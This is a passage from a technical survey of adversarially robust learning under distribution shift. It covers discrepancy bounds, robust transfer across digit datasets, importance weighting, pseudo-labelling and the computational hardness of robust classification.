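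2M(R_S + R_T) + 3M( √(ln(1/c)/m_S) + √(ln(1/c)/m_T) ),

where R_S and R_T are the adversarial complexities on the two samples, m_S and m_T are the sample sizes, and c sets the confidence level. With 7,438 inputs from each domain, M = 1 and c = 0.05, the square-root terms alone add 12 percentage points.

These terms account only for the error in estimating the discrepancy from samples. The paper's theorem adds them to the true discrepancy, but the proof needs them only when the sample discrepancy replaces it. For a class with bounded weights, they shrink to zero as the number of unlabelled samples grows, while the discrepancy and J do not. The complexity therefore can't explain a loss of robustness that persists with unlimited data.

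For linear classifiers, a learner could also start from the clean discrepancy. Deng and colleagues bound the difference between the two discrepancies by a term proportional to ε√n times the average length of the inputs, where n is the number of input coordinates and ε is the most the adversary can change each one. (The printed proof drops a further term in ε².)

### Linear classifiers and a quadratic attack

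A linear classifier with weights w outputs the sign of the score w·x. The theorem requires the p-norm of w to be at most W. The 1-norm, written ‖w‖₁, is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and the 2-norm is the Euclidean length of w. Two classifiers with weights w and w′ agree on x when the product of their scores, (w·x)(w′·x), is positive. Deng and colleagues study the Rademacher complexity of this product.

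On a single distribution, the adversary only has to lower one score against a fixed label, and the most it can lower it by is ε‖w‖₁. With two classifiers, it must choose one perturbation δ to minimize

(w·(x + δ))(w′·(x + δ)),

which contains the term (w·δ)(w′·δ) and is therefore quadratic in δ. A move that helps against one classifier may hurt against the other. The solution is simple when the weight vectors are equal or opposite. If w′ = w, the adversary shrinks |w·x| by ε‖w‖₁, but not below zero, and the product is the square of what remains. If w′ = −w, it enlarges |w·x| by the same amount, and the product is minus the square of the result.

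A single example with one coordinate, x = 1, shows the adversary's effect on complexity when W = 1 and ε = 0.1. Without an adversary, the class matches the sign 1 with w′ = w and the sign −1 with w′ = −w. Each sign gives a value of 1, so the complexity is 1. An adversary makes agreement harder to produce, which lowers the value for the sign 1 to 0.9² = 0.81. It also makes disagreement easier to produce, which raises the value for the sign −1 to 1.1² = 1.21. The increase is slightly larger than the decrease, so the complexity, which is the average of the two values, rises to 1.01.

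For m examples, Deng and colleagues prove that

adversarial complexity ≤ clean complexity + C·W²·√(n ln m / m)·a(a + X), with a = ε·n^(1/q),

where 1/p + 1/q = 1, X is the largest q-norm of any input, and C is a constant. For p = 1, q is infinite and a is just ε. The images in their experiments have 28 × 28 pixels, so n is 784. If ε is 8/255, pixel values go up to 1 and the longest image has Euclidean length 10, then √n·a(a + X) is about 0.9 for p = 1 and about 270 for p = 2. This comparison favours p = 1 because, for the same W, a limit on the 1-norm allows far fewer classifiers.

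Even for p = 1, the extra term contains √n, which a bound for a single distribution can avoid. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) bounds the extra complexity of a single ReLU unit, which outputs its score if positive and 0 otherwise, by εW/(2√m) for the same p and the same kind of adversary. Deng and colleagues think their bound's heavier dependence on dimension probably comes from coupling two classifiers.

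They also test the theorem's suggestion to keep the 1-norm of the weights small. They adversarially train a linear classifier on MNIST with a penalty on this norm, and a larger penalty reduces the drop in robust accuracy from MNIST to other digit datasets. They report only the drop, which would also shrink if the penalty lowered robust accuracy on MNIST.

#### Diversity of the data

The clean complexity depends on the spectral norm of the matrix Σ σᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Deng and colleagues' conclusion that more diverse data makes adaptation harder is true if "diverse" means that the inputs are longer, but not if it means that they point in more directions. For example, suppose there are 10,000 inputs of length 1 in 100 dimensions. If they all point in the same direction, the expected norm is about 80, the typical size of a sum of 10,000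 random signs. If they are spread evenly over 100 perpendicular directions, the expected norm falls to about 27, because it is now the size of the largest of 100 sums, each of only 100 signs.

#### Two-layer networks

For networks with one hidden layer of k ReLU units, the paper has an upper bound but no lower bound. Suppose that each unit's weights have p-norm at most W, the absolute output weights sum to at most A, and every input has q-norm X. The adversarial complexity is then at most of order

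A²W²(X² + n^(2/q)ε²)·√(kn ln m / m),

plus a smaller term. For the image sizes above and p = 2, the adversary raises the factor in brackets from 100 to 100.8, or less than 1%. The dimension and the width matter much more. The product of two networks' outputs can't exceed A²W² times the bracket, so the bound is informative only when kn ln m is smaller than m. With 1,000 hidden units, that takes about 13 million images, ignoring constants. For a single distribution, *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) gives bounds for any number of layers.

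### Is robust adaptation provably harder?

The claim of hardness rests on the other half of the theorem for linear classifiers, which compares the adversarial complexity with the clean one from below. Let Q be the clean complexity for p = 2. The paper states that

adversarial complexity ≥ clean complexity for p ≤ 2, and
adversarial complexity ≥ clean complexity + (1 − n^(1−2/p))·Q for p > 2.

The paper's abstract says the adversarial complexity is "always greater" than the clean complexity, but for p ≤ 2 the theorem shows only that it is at least as large. For p > 2, the correction is negative. With n = 100 and p = 4, it is (1 − 10)·Q = −9Q. The clean complexity then lies between Q and 10Q, so the theorem's lower bound on the adversarial complexity lies between −8Q and Q, which is never more than the clean complexity. The minus sign follows from the proof, which obtains the correction by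 subtracting an upper bound of n^(1−2/p)·Q on the clean complexity from a lower bound of Q on the adversarial complexity.

The proof also has a gap that affects every p. Its lower bound on the adversarial complexity relies on choosing weights for each pattern of signs and setting w′ = w. For one example with x = 1, this gives a clean product of 1, which matches the sign 1 but not the sign −1. The two contributions are therefore 1 and −1, which average to 0 rather than the 1 used in the proof. Matching the sign −1 requires w′ = −w.

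The same thing happens with more examples and coordinates. The chosen w is the direction in which Σ σᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ stretches most, and with w′ = w the clean term has the sign of the corresponding eigenvalue. Reversing all the σᵢ reverses that sign, so the term averages to zero. The paper uses this symmetry to cancel the terms that contain the perturbation, but the symmetry also cancels the clean term, which leaves only the trivial bound that the adversarial complexity is at least 0. For p < 2, the chosen w may also violate the limit on its p-norm, because it has Euclidean length W. With 100 equal weights, for example, its 1-norm is 10W.

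The inequality for p ≤ 2 may still be true. It holds in the one-example case, where the complexity rises from 1 to 1.01, but the argument in the February 2023 version does not prove it in general.

A correct proof would still leave two steps missing. The theorem is about the complexity of the product of scores, while the bound on target error contains the complexity of a loss. If the loss is a function of the product that changes at a rate of at most L, its complexity is at most L times that of the product. An upper bound for the product therefore gives an upper bound for the loss, but a lower bound doesn't carry over in the same way, so the larger product complexity need not make the loss complexity larger.

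The choice of loss also makes it hard to combine the two results. The bound on target error requires a loss that obeys the triangle inequality. Counting errors gives such a loss, but its value jumps at the boundary, so no finite L exists. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − product), has a finite L but breaks the triangle inequality. If three classifiers give an input the scores 0.1, 10 and 0.1, the loss is 0 between the first and second and between the second and third, but 0.99 between the first and third. Squared loss also breaks the inequality, and for regression with this loss Deng and colleagues give a separate bound in which the robust source error is multiplied by six.

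The argument for hardness is also missing a lower bound, because the paper proves only an upper bound. Proving hardness would require source and target distributions on which every learner has high robust error, including learners that use the unlabelled target inputs, and the paper constructs none. For example, a learner that first adapts to clean target inputs and then trains robustly on its own predicted labels does not rely on this upper bound.

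Deng and colleagues can still claim the bound with its adversarial discrepancy and the upper bounds on complexity. The upper bound for linear classifiers is evidence against hardness, because it shows that the adversary makes the discrepancy at most polynomially harder to estimate. Robust adaptation is at least as hard as clean adaptation in the worst case, but this follows without a hardness theorem because clean adaptation is a special case.

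### Robustness across five kinds of digits

The experiments are better evidence than the theorem that robustness transfers poorly. Deng and colleagues used five datasets of digits, each cut to 7,438 images: MNIST, SVHN, USPS, MNIST-M (MNIST digits on photographic backgrounds) and SynthDigits (computer-generated digits). They trained a convolutional network on each and tested it on all five, against an adversary who could change each pixel by up to 8/255. The networks saw no target data in training, so the results measure transfer without adaptation.

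Adversarially trained networks lost more robust accuracy than clean accuracy in 13 of the 20 pairs of different datasets. For example, a network trained on SynthDigits had 95.6% clean accuracy and 84.8% robust accuracy on SynthDigits, but 64.1% and 17.9% on SVHN. In the other seven pairs, robust accuracy fell less than clean accuracy or rose. A network trained on MNIST-M had 76.8% robust accuracy on MNIST-M and 94.5% on MNIST. Deng and colleagues suggest that training on a complicated source may produce more robust features, but they leave the reason open.

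A simpler explanation is that the datasets differ in how much robustness they allow. Even a network trained on SVHN reached only 42.6% robust accuracy on SVHN. Of the 66.9 points that the SynthDigits network lost, 42.2 are therefore the gap between the two datasets when each network is tested on the dataset it was trained on. To remove this effect, the last two columns of the table show how far each network falls short of one trained on the test dataset, calculated from the reported accuracies of the adversarially trained networks.

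| Trained on | Tested on | Change in clean accuracy | Change in robust accuracy | Clean shortfall | Robust shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthDigits | SVHN | −31.5 | −66.9 | 12.1 | 24.7 |
| MNIST | MNIST-M | −49.5 | −66.4 | 43.5 | 44.9 |
| USPS | SVHN | −89.1 | −92.3 | 66.5 | 37.3 |
| MNIST-M | MNIST | +4.0 | +17.7 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| SVHN | SynthDigits | +2.7 | +17.6 | 16.7 | 24.6 |
| SVHN | MNIST | −20.0 | +4.0 | 42.8 | 51.7 |

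Measured this way, the robust shortfall is larger than the clean one in 16 of the 20 pairs, including pairs where robust accuracy rose. The four exceptions all have clean accuracy below 30% on the test dataset, and three of them have SVHN as the target, where there is little robust accuracy to lose. The pattern Deng and colleagues describe is therefore stronger than their comparison suggests, at least for this network and these digit datasets.

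*Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* (2022) tested adversarially trained networks on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, with perturbations limited to 4/255 per pixel. Clean accuracy fell 19.7 points, from 90.7% on the source to 71.0% on the target. Robust accuracy fell by almost the same amount, 20.9 points, from 66.4% to 45.5%.

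### Can robust training on the source help on clean target inputs?

The positive result of Deng and colleagues, which links robustness on the source to clean accuracy on the target, covers linear classifiers and domains with the same labelling rule. The precise statement is

clean target error of h ≤ robust source error of h + V.

The residual V comes from the source inputs near the boundary of h. The adversary can push each of them to either side, which determines whether h classifies it correctly. Different choices produce different error rates on the source, and V is the distance from the clean target error to the nearest of these rates. A stronger adversary controls more inputs and can produce more rates, so for a given classifier V shrinks or stays the same.

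The highest rate the adversary can produce is the robust source error. If the clean target error is higher, V is the difference, and the right side of the inequality equals the clean target error. If the clean target error is lower, the robust source error is already an upper bound and V adds nothing. The inequality holds in both cases, but it guarantees a small target error only if V is known to be small, and V depends on target labels.

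In the worked example with a reach of 0.05, the threshold 0.35 has no robust source errors and a clean target error of 5%, so V is 5%. V reaches its maximum of 100% when a classifier is right by a wide margin on every source input and wrong on every target input.

Deng and colleagues argue that ordinary training gives a looser guarantee because V is larger without an adversary. But the bound also includes the source error, and the clean source error is smaller than the robust one. Without an adversary, V is the difference between the clean errors in the two domains, so when the target error is larger, the bound is exact and cannot be looser than the bound with an adversary.

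The earlier pairing bound gives a more useful version of the result. With no adversary on the target, every classifier's clean target error is at most its robust source error against an adversary with reach s, plus m(s), the share of pairs that are more than s apart or have different labels. The term m(s) depends on the domains, not on the classifier. If the two inputs in every pair are within s of each other and have the same label, m(s) is zero, and robustness on the source guarantees clean accuracy on the target. This is the case in the worked example with a reach of 0.1.

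That explanation probably doesn't apply to the digits, because a change of 8/255 per pixel can't turn a handwritten digit into a photograph of a house number. Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training raised robust target accuracy in all 20 pairs, but it raised clean target accuracy in only 10 and lowered it in the other 10. Networks trained on MNIST gained 8.8 points of clean accuracy on average, including a rise from 34.7% to 49.5% on MNIST-M. The other 16 pairs lost 1.4 points on average, and the clean accuracy of the SynthDigits network on SVHN fell from 73.0% to 64.1%.

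*Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* finds that adversarially trained networks tend to generalize worse to new domains than ordinary ones. The evidence for adversarial training is more favourable when the learner can fine-tune on labelled target examples. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that robust networks often did better than ordinary ones after transfer to new classification tasks, although they were less accurate on ImageNet, the large image dataset they were first trained on. *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (2020) reports a similar advantage after retraining only the last few layers. *Adversarial Training Helps Transfer Learning via Better Representations* (Zhun Deng, Zhang and colleagues) studies the same situation in theory. In all three cases the learner has target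 labels, which can correct a mismatch between the domains that source robustness alone would not.

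## When robust adaptation needs few extra examples

The 2026 results on robust learning from a single distribution imply that handling perturbations adds little to the number of examples that domain adaptation needs in two cases. The first is when the density ratio is bounded and some classifier is robust on the source, and the second is when clean adaptation already works. Both guarantees follow in a few lines from published theorems and assume unlimited computing time.

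### Robust source data and a bounded density ratio

Suppose that covariate shift holds and that the density ratio is at most B. The adversary can turn the same inputs into errors in both domains, and no set of inputs is more than B times as likely under the target as under the source, so every classifier h satisfies

robust target error of h ≤ B × robust source error of h.

The density ratio only has to be bounded at unperturbed inputs, so it is not a problem if some perturbed inputs land where the source distribution has no mass.

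If some classifier in the class has zero robust error on the source, the learners of Montasser and of Hanneke and Shaeiri reach a robust source error of ε/B with on the order of B(d + log(1/δ))/ε labelled source examples. The learned classifier then has robust error at most ε on every target whose density ratio is at most B, and training it requires no target data.

When the source in the threshold example puts 2% of its mass on the two middle bands, B is 10. Under attack, the threshold 0.35 fails on the whole lower band, so its robust error is 1% on the source and 10% on the target, exactly B times as high.

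In this example, RERM needs the extra examples to cover two narrow intervals. To guarantee a robust target error of at most 1%, its sample must include one input between 0.39 and 0.40 and one between 0.60 and 0.61. Each interval holds 0.1% of the source distribution, so about 3,700 source examples are enough with 95% confidence. Each holds 1% of the target distribution, so about 370 labelled target examples would give the same guarantee.

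In general, a learner can't avoid the factor B, even without an adversary. A region can hold 2ε of the target's probability but only 2ε/B of the source's. Until the learner has on the order of B/ε source examples, it will probably have none from this region and must guess the labels there. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) gives a lower bound of this order for estimating a function's average over the target, even if the learner knows both input distributions exactly.

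### When no classifier is robust on the source

If the lowest robust source error in the class is 2% and B is 10, the same argument guarantees only that the robust target error is at most about 20%, and more data do not improve this. RERM can do this badly even when the class contains a much better classifier. Suppose the class has two classifiers, h₁ and h₂. The adversary can fool h₁ on both middle bands, which hold 2% of the source and 20% of the target. It can fool h₂ on 3% of the source, all outside the bands, where the target is about 0.82 times as dense as the source. The robust target error of h₂ is only about 2.4%, but with enough source data RERM chooses h₁ because its robust source error is lower.

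Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, prove the corresponding result for regression. If some function in the class is within ε of the truth at every input, its squared target error is at most ε², but least squares can have a squared target error close to Bε² even with unlimited source data. Their method avoids the factor B by comparing candidate functions only on inputs where their predictions differ noticeably, and it needs no information about the target. The method doesn't carry over to classification, because a classifier whose output is always less than 1 away from the true label makes no errors.

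#### Weighting the robust loss

Importance weighting can correct the choice between h₁ and h₂ if the learner knows the density ratio w(x) and applies it to the robust loss, which is 1 if the adversary can cause an error and 0 otherwise. The average weighted loss over the source equals the robust target error, because multiplying an input's source probability by w(x) gives its target probability. The weight is evaluated at the original input x, not at the perturbed point. In the example, band inputs get weight 10 and the others about 0.82, so the weighted errors are 20% for h₁ and 2.4% for h₂.

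Weighting makes the estimates noisier. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, show that the noise depends mainly on D, the average of w(x)² over the source. For a finite class of k classifiers and m examples, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier's target error exceeds its weighted sample error by at most

2B(ln k + ln(1/δ))/(3m) + √(2D(ln k + ln(1/δ))/m).

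The proof requires only that the loss be between 0 and 1, so it also covers robust loss. In the example, D is about 2.65, well below B. With two classifiers, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the bound is 4.7 percentage points.

For infinite classes, the theorem requires the set of loss functions to have finite dimension. A class of VC dimension 1 can produce a set of robust losses with infinite dimension, which is also why robust empirical risk minimization (RERM) can fail on a single distribution. Minimizing the weighted robust loss therefore does not remove the need for an improper learner.

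Rejection sampling, which Cortes and colleagues mention as an alternative to weighting, gets around this. The learner keeps each source example with probability w(x)/B, which on average keeps one in B. Under covariate shift, the kept examples are a labelled sample from the target, so the learner can run Hanneke and Shaeiri's agnostic learner on them. With on the order of B(d + log(1/δ))/ε² source examples, the robust target error is at most ε above the best in the class, even if every classifier does badly on the source.

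This works for a source without a robust classifier, but only if the weights are known and bounded. If the learner estimates the weights, the weighted robust error of a classifier can be off by as much as the average absolute error of the weights on the source. *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* reports that plugging in estimated weights works poorly unless the estimate converges almost as fast as in a parametric model, which has a fixed number of parameters. The paper's method is less sensitive to such errors, and for parametric models it reaches an error of order 1/n with n examples. Without such assumptions, the lower bound of Ben-David and Urner still applies.

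Unbounded weights can make learning unreliable even when the learner knows them. In an example from Cortes and colleagues, the source and target are both normal with mean 0, but the source has a standard deviation of 1 and the target has a standard deviation of 10. Among 10,000 source examples, the most extreme is likely to lie a little over 4 from the mean. Its weight is about 900, compared with 0.1 for an example at the mean, so a few extreme points determine which classifier looks best. For normal distributions, the variance of the weights is finite only if the source's standard deviation is more than about 71% of the target's. In one of their experiments, the error stayed near 50% even with 5,000 examples when this ratio was 0.3, but learning succeeded when it was 0.75.

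### Labelling target data with a clean classifier

A learner can also handle the distribution shift first, with a clean adaptation method, and then deal with the adversary. Suppose the first step produces a classifier g with clean target error η. The learner uses g to assign labels, called *pseudo-labels*, to fresh unlabelled target inputs, then runs an agnostic robust learner on the pseudo-labelled data.

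Let R(h) be the robust target error of h, and let R_g(h) be the same error measured against g's labels. They can differ only because of inputs that g mislabels, so they differ by at most η for every h. Let h\* be the classifier with the lowest robust target error in the class, and let ĥ be the learner's output.

1. R(ĥ) ≤ R_g(ĥ) + η, by the comparison above.
2. R_g(ĥ) ≤ R_g(h\*) + ε, because ĥ comes within ε of the best classifier for the pseudo-labels.
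3. R_g(h\*) ≤ R(h\*) + η, by the comparison above.
4. Together, R(ĥ) ≤ R(h\*) + 2η + ε.

The agnostic learner needs on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² unlabelled target inputs. For ε = 0.02, this is 2,500 times (d + log(1/δ)) up to a constant factor, or about 32,500 for d = 10 and δ = 0.05. If η = 0.05, the robust error is then at most 12 percentage points above the best possible in the class. If some classifier is perfectly robust on the target, the best robust error on the pseudo-labels is at most 5%, so the sharper version of Hanneke and Shaeiri's bound reduces the factor from 2,500 to about 175.

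Attias, Hanneke and Mansour (2022), in *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability*, introduced this two-stage method for a single distribution, where g comes from a small labelled sample. Their argument also applies to adaptation because the second stage doesn't depend on how the learner obtained g.

The method can correct some of g's mistakes. In the original threshold example, if g is the threshold 0.35, it wrongly labels inputs between 0.35 and 0.4 as 1 and has a robust target error of 10%. No threshold can robustly fit both these labels and the zeros just below 0.35, so RERM errs on the smaller group. With a large sample, it returns a threshold between about 0.40 and 0.55, with a true robust error of at most 5%.

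The factor 2 in 2η is nevertheless unavoidable for a learner that relies on the pseudo-labels alone. Suppose h\* makes no errors, while another classifier errs on 10% of the target, including the 5% that g mislabels. Each disagrees with g on 5% of inputs, so the learner has no basis for preferring h\*.

#### What the guarantee assumes

The proof assumes that the learner knows the perturbation map, that d is finite, and that the fresh target inputs are independent of the data that produced g. The learner must also be allowed to output a vote and use unlimited computation. The most demanding assumption is that η is small, which the learner can't check without target labels. The proof doesn't use covariate shift or a bounded density ratio.

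Under these assumptions, when unlabelled target inputs are plentiful and computation is unlimited, perturbations add little to the amount of data adaptation needs. Robust adaptation requires a further sample of unlabelled inputs and a clean classifier accurate enough that 2η is acceptable. Perturbations can still raise the lowest achievable error R(h\*), which more data cannot reduce.

Pseudo-labels also help with sources for which the density-ratio argument fails. If many source inputs lie close to the true boundary, every classifier has high robust error on the source, and B times that error may be a useless bound. But a clean classifier can learn the boundary precisely from those inputs, so it can be very accurate on a target whose classes are far apart. The pseudo-label bound is then close to zero.

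### How far unlabelled data can replace labels

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, observe that a robust classifier must be stable around natural inputs, and that learning this stability shouldn't require labels. They prove this for the Gaussian data of Schmidt and colleagues, where robust learning needs many more examples than ordinary learning. Their learner averages y·x over a few labelled examples, uses the result to label many unlabelled inputs, and then averages y·x over those.

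Suppose n₀ labelled examples are enough for a clean error of at most 1/3. If the number of dimensions N is large and an adversary can change each coordinate by up to ρ, a robust error of at most 0.1% takes 4n₀ρ²√(N/n₀) labelled examples. Self-training achieves the same robust error with n₀ labelled examples and 288n₀ρ²√(N/n₀) unlabelled ones. It thus needs up to 72 times as many inputs, but the number of labels no longer grows with N.

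The general pseudo-label bound would be useless here, since 2η is 2/3. Self-training still works because the wrong labels weaken the signal in the average without changing its direction. If two thirds of the labels are right, the signal shrinks to one third of its length, while the noise shrinks as the sample grows. This depends on the symmetry of the Gaussian model. If a classifier systematically mislabels one kind of target input, as can happen after a shift, the errors don't cancel.

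*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) independently proves that unlabelled examples can replace labelled ones in this model up to a constant factor. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) shows that a single label is enough, given enough unlabelled inputs. Both results concern a single distribution. Carmon and colleagues also consider unlabelled data of which only a share α is relevant and the rest carries no signal. The learner then needs 1/α times as many relevant inputs and 1/α² times as many inputs in total. If a tenth of the data is relevant, the total is 100 times as large. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (2020) extends the theory to unlabelled data from a shifted domain.

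Experiments on images support the idea. Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images to the 50,000 labelled ones in CIFAR-10. They used an ordinarily trained network to label the new images, then trained a second network robustly on the combined set. The second network had 62.5% robust accuracy and 89.7% clean accuracy, compared with 55.4% and 84.9% for the training method it builds on. With ordinary training on the same data, its robust accuracy was 0%. On SVHN, adding 531,000 unlabelled images raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 points, and using their true labels added at most one more point. The extra images in both datasets closely resembled the labelled ones, so these experiments do not test adaptation.

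#### How many labels are necessary

Attias and colleagues answer this question for general classes when some classifier is perfectly robust. The number of labels needed depends on a quantity smaller than the VC dimension. We call it the *robust VC dimension*, d_U. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way while keeping the label constant across each input's perturbation set. For linear classifiers on inputs of length at most 1, with perturbations of length up to 0.1, d_U is about 100 regardless of the number of coordinates. For CIFAR-10-sized images, the ordinary VC dimension of linear classifiers is 3,073.

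To benefit from this, the first stage treats a classifier as undefined, and therefore wrong, at every input where the adversary can change its answer. This adds no errors for a perfectly robust classifier, because it is never undefined on the data. The modified class has VC dimension d_U, so about d_U/ε labels, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to learn a classifier that assigns accurate pseudo-labels. The second stage runs a robust learner on the pseudo-labelled data. In 2022 this required on the order of d·d\*/ε unlabelled inputs, where d\* is the dual VC dimension, but using Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner reduces this to (d + log(1/δ))/ε.

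The two-stage method can be combined with the density-ratio argument. If some classifier is perfectly robust on the source and the density ratio is at most B, the first stage can use source labels and aim for a clean source error of ε/(3B). The clean target error is then at most ε/3, and running the second stage to accuracy ε/3 gives a robust target error of at most ε. Up to constants and logarithms, this takes B·d_U/ε source labels and d/ε unlabelled target inputs. For the linear classifiers above, with B = 10 and ε = 0.05, that is 20,000 source labels and about 61,000 unlabelled target inputs. With source data alone, the learner would need about 615,000 source labels.

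The saving is more limited when no classifier is perfectly robust. If the lowest robust error in the class is R\*, the clean classifier may already have an error of about R\*, and the pseudo-label bound gives 3R\* + ε. Attias and colleagues prove that, with a number of labels proportional to d_U, a learner can't guarantee an error below about 1.5R\* in general. Reaching R\* + ε can require far more labels, even if the learner knows the input distribution exactly.

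Attias and colleagues show that the 2019 impossibility proof for proper learners still holds when the learner also receives any finite number of unlabelled inputs, so the impossibility carries over to the joint task. But a proper learner can succeed if it knows exactly which inputs can occur, because it can then discard every classifier that the adversary could fool on one of those inputs and use ordinary learning with the rest.

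### What a few target labels add

We can check the assumption that η is small with a few target labels. If g makes no errors on 59 randomly chosen labelled target inputs, its target error is below 5% with 95% confidence, however the source and target are related. Target labels can also be used to improve g. *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020) determines by how much, for clean error when the source and target share the same best classifier.

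They measure the relation between the domains by a *transfer exponent* κ. It is the smallest number for which every classifier satisfies

(excess target error)^κ ≤ C × excess source error,

where C is a constant and excess error is error above the best in the class. In the realizable setting, a density ratio of at most B gives an exponent of at most 1 with C = B. But the exponent can be small even when B is infinite. For example, let the inputs of each domain lie on a sphere around the origin, with different radii, and let the classifiers be half-spaces whose boundary passes through the origin. The domains have no input in common, yet every classifier has the same clean error in both, so κ is 1.

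With n_S source labels, n_T target labels and no label noise, the best guaranteed target error is roughly the smaller of (d/n_S)^(1/κ) and d/n_T. For d = 10 and κ = 2, either 100,000 source labels or 1,000 target labels give an error of about 1%. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) describes n_S^(1/κ) as the effective amount of data that the source contributes.

Up to constants, a learner that ignores the less informative sample does as well as any other, but which sample is less informative is usually unknown. Choosing between two classifiers by their error on held-out target data adds an error of about 1/√n_T, which is 3% for 1,000 labels, more than the 1% that either sample allows. Hanneke and Kpotufe instead minimize target error among the classifiers whose source error is close to the lowest. This achieves the optimal rate even when κ is unknown. If source and target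 labels have different prices, unlabelled inputs from both domains can also help decide which labels to buy.

Source labels can be more useful than target labels when κ is below 1, for example because source inputs are concentrated near the boundary. Such a source is well suited to training g, even though there may be no classifier that is robust on it.

*Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift* (2018) shows that for clean transfer, by contrast, knowing both input distributions exactly doesn't improve the rate at which error falls when the only assumptions about the labels are smoothness-type ones. The unlabelled target inputs in the pseudo-label method therefore help mainly with the adversary, not with the shift.

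In regression, combining source and target samples can be better than using either alone. Zamolodtchikov (2026), in *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift*, finds this for some pairs of distributions with unbounded inputs. In one case his formulas cover, a million source examples alone or 100 million target examples alone would give a squared error of about 10⁻⁴, while using both would give about 3 × 10⁻⁵, ignoring constants and logarithms. A source with heavier tails supplies the rare, extreme inputs that the target sample lacks.

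### Competing with a stronger adversary

Before 2026, theorists looked for weaker goals that would let robust learning need fewer examples. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance* (2022) defines *tolerant* robust learning, in which the learner faces an adversary with reach r but only has to match the best classifier's robust error against a stronger adversary with reach (1 + γ)r.

*Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2025) gives a simple learner for this goal. When some classifier is perfectly robust at the larger reach, the learner runs RERM once at that reach. To classify a point, it takes a majority vote of the resulting classifier's predictions over the ball of radius γr around the point. The vote removes small pockets of errors, such as the isolated weak points in the class that defeats proper learners.

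1. Around each input, choose k test points in the ball of radius (1 + γ)r so that any error region above a certain volume contains at least one of them.
2. With only k perturbations per input, robust errors have a VC dimension of at most about d log k. RERM therefore generalizes, and on most new inputs its classifier is correct at all k points.
3. Any errors near such an input then fill too little volume to win a majority in a ball of radius γr, so the smoothed classifier is correct throughout the adversary's reach.

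In p dimensions, a ball of radius γr fills a share (γ/(1 + γ))^p of the larger ball of radius (1 + γ)r, so log k grows like p·log(1 + 1/γ). For a CIFAR-10 image and γ = 0.1, this multiplies d by about 7,400. Montasser points out that his bound avoids this factor even without tolerance. Tolerance therefore no longer reduces the number of examples, but it still lets a learner make a single RERM call where a vote may need exponentially many. Ashtiani and colleagues also use smoothing to simplify the semi-supervised method of Attias and colleagues. They prove that proper learners can fail even with tolerance, so the smoothing step is essential.

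The weaker goal can allow considerably more error. In the threshold example, the lowest achievable robust error on the target is zero at a reach of 0.1 but 4% at a reach of 0.12. With γ = 0.2, a tolerant learner facing an adversary with a reach of 0.1 is guaranteed only 4% plus ε.

Training against a stronger adversary can also help under distribution shift. If each target input can be paired with a source input of the same label at most s away, then by the earlier pairing bound, the robust target error at reach r is at most the robust source error at reach r + s. If some classifier is perfectly robust on the source at reach r + s, on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε labelled source examples are enough, even when the density ratio is infinite.

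The original threshold example meets this condition with r = 0.05 and s = 0.1, provided that the rest of the target has the same shape as the source. The threshold 0.5 has zero robust error on the source at a reach of 0.15. With enough source data, RERM at that reach returns a threshold between about 0.45 and 0.55, and every threshold in that range has zero robust error on the target at a reach of 0.05. The learner needs no target data for this, but it needs an advance bound on how far the inputs may have moved.

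## The computing cost of robustness to perturbations

The learners in the previous section may use unlimited computing time. This assumption can hide the entire difficulty of the pseudo-label method, because there may be no fast algorithm for the robust training step even when the clean classifier is perfect and unlabelled inputs are plentiful. Lange and Vasilyan (2025), in *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*, wrote that any gap in hardness between robust and ordinary learning must be computational. Hanneke and Shaeiri's sample bounds have since established this for worst-case guarantees.

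### A task with a secret key

*Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) describes a task that is trivial on clean inputs but that no fast learner can solve robustly. The task uses a *pseudorandom function* F_k, which is easy to compute with the secret key k. Without the key, no fast algorithm can distinguish its values from those of a completely random function. Such functions exist if there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. The task also uses an error-correcting code, which turns a message into a longer string. A fast decoder can recover the message from this string even if an adversary flips up to one eighth of its bits.

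A random key k, unknown to the learner, defines the task. Each example arises as follows.

1. Draw a label b, either 0 or 1, and a random string x.
2. Let c be F_k(x) if b is 0, and the opposite bit if b is 1.
3. The input is the bit b followed by the encoded message (x, c).

On unperturbed inputs, a classifier only has to output the first bit. A robust classifier also exists, and it is fast for anyone who has the key. It ignores the first bit, decodes the rest and compares c with F_k(x). If the encoded message has 8,000 bits, this classifier is correct even after an adversary flips any 1,000 of them.

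A learner needs few examples to identify such a classifier. With a 128-bit key, about 9,200 are enough to identify, with 95% confidence, a key whose classifier has a robust error of at most 1%. But the obvious way to find that key is to try all 2¹²⁸ possibilities, and the assumption about F_k rules out any fast method.

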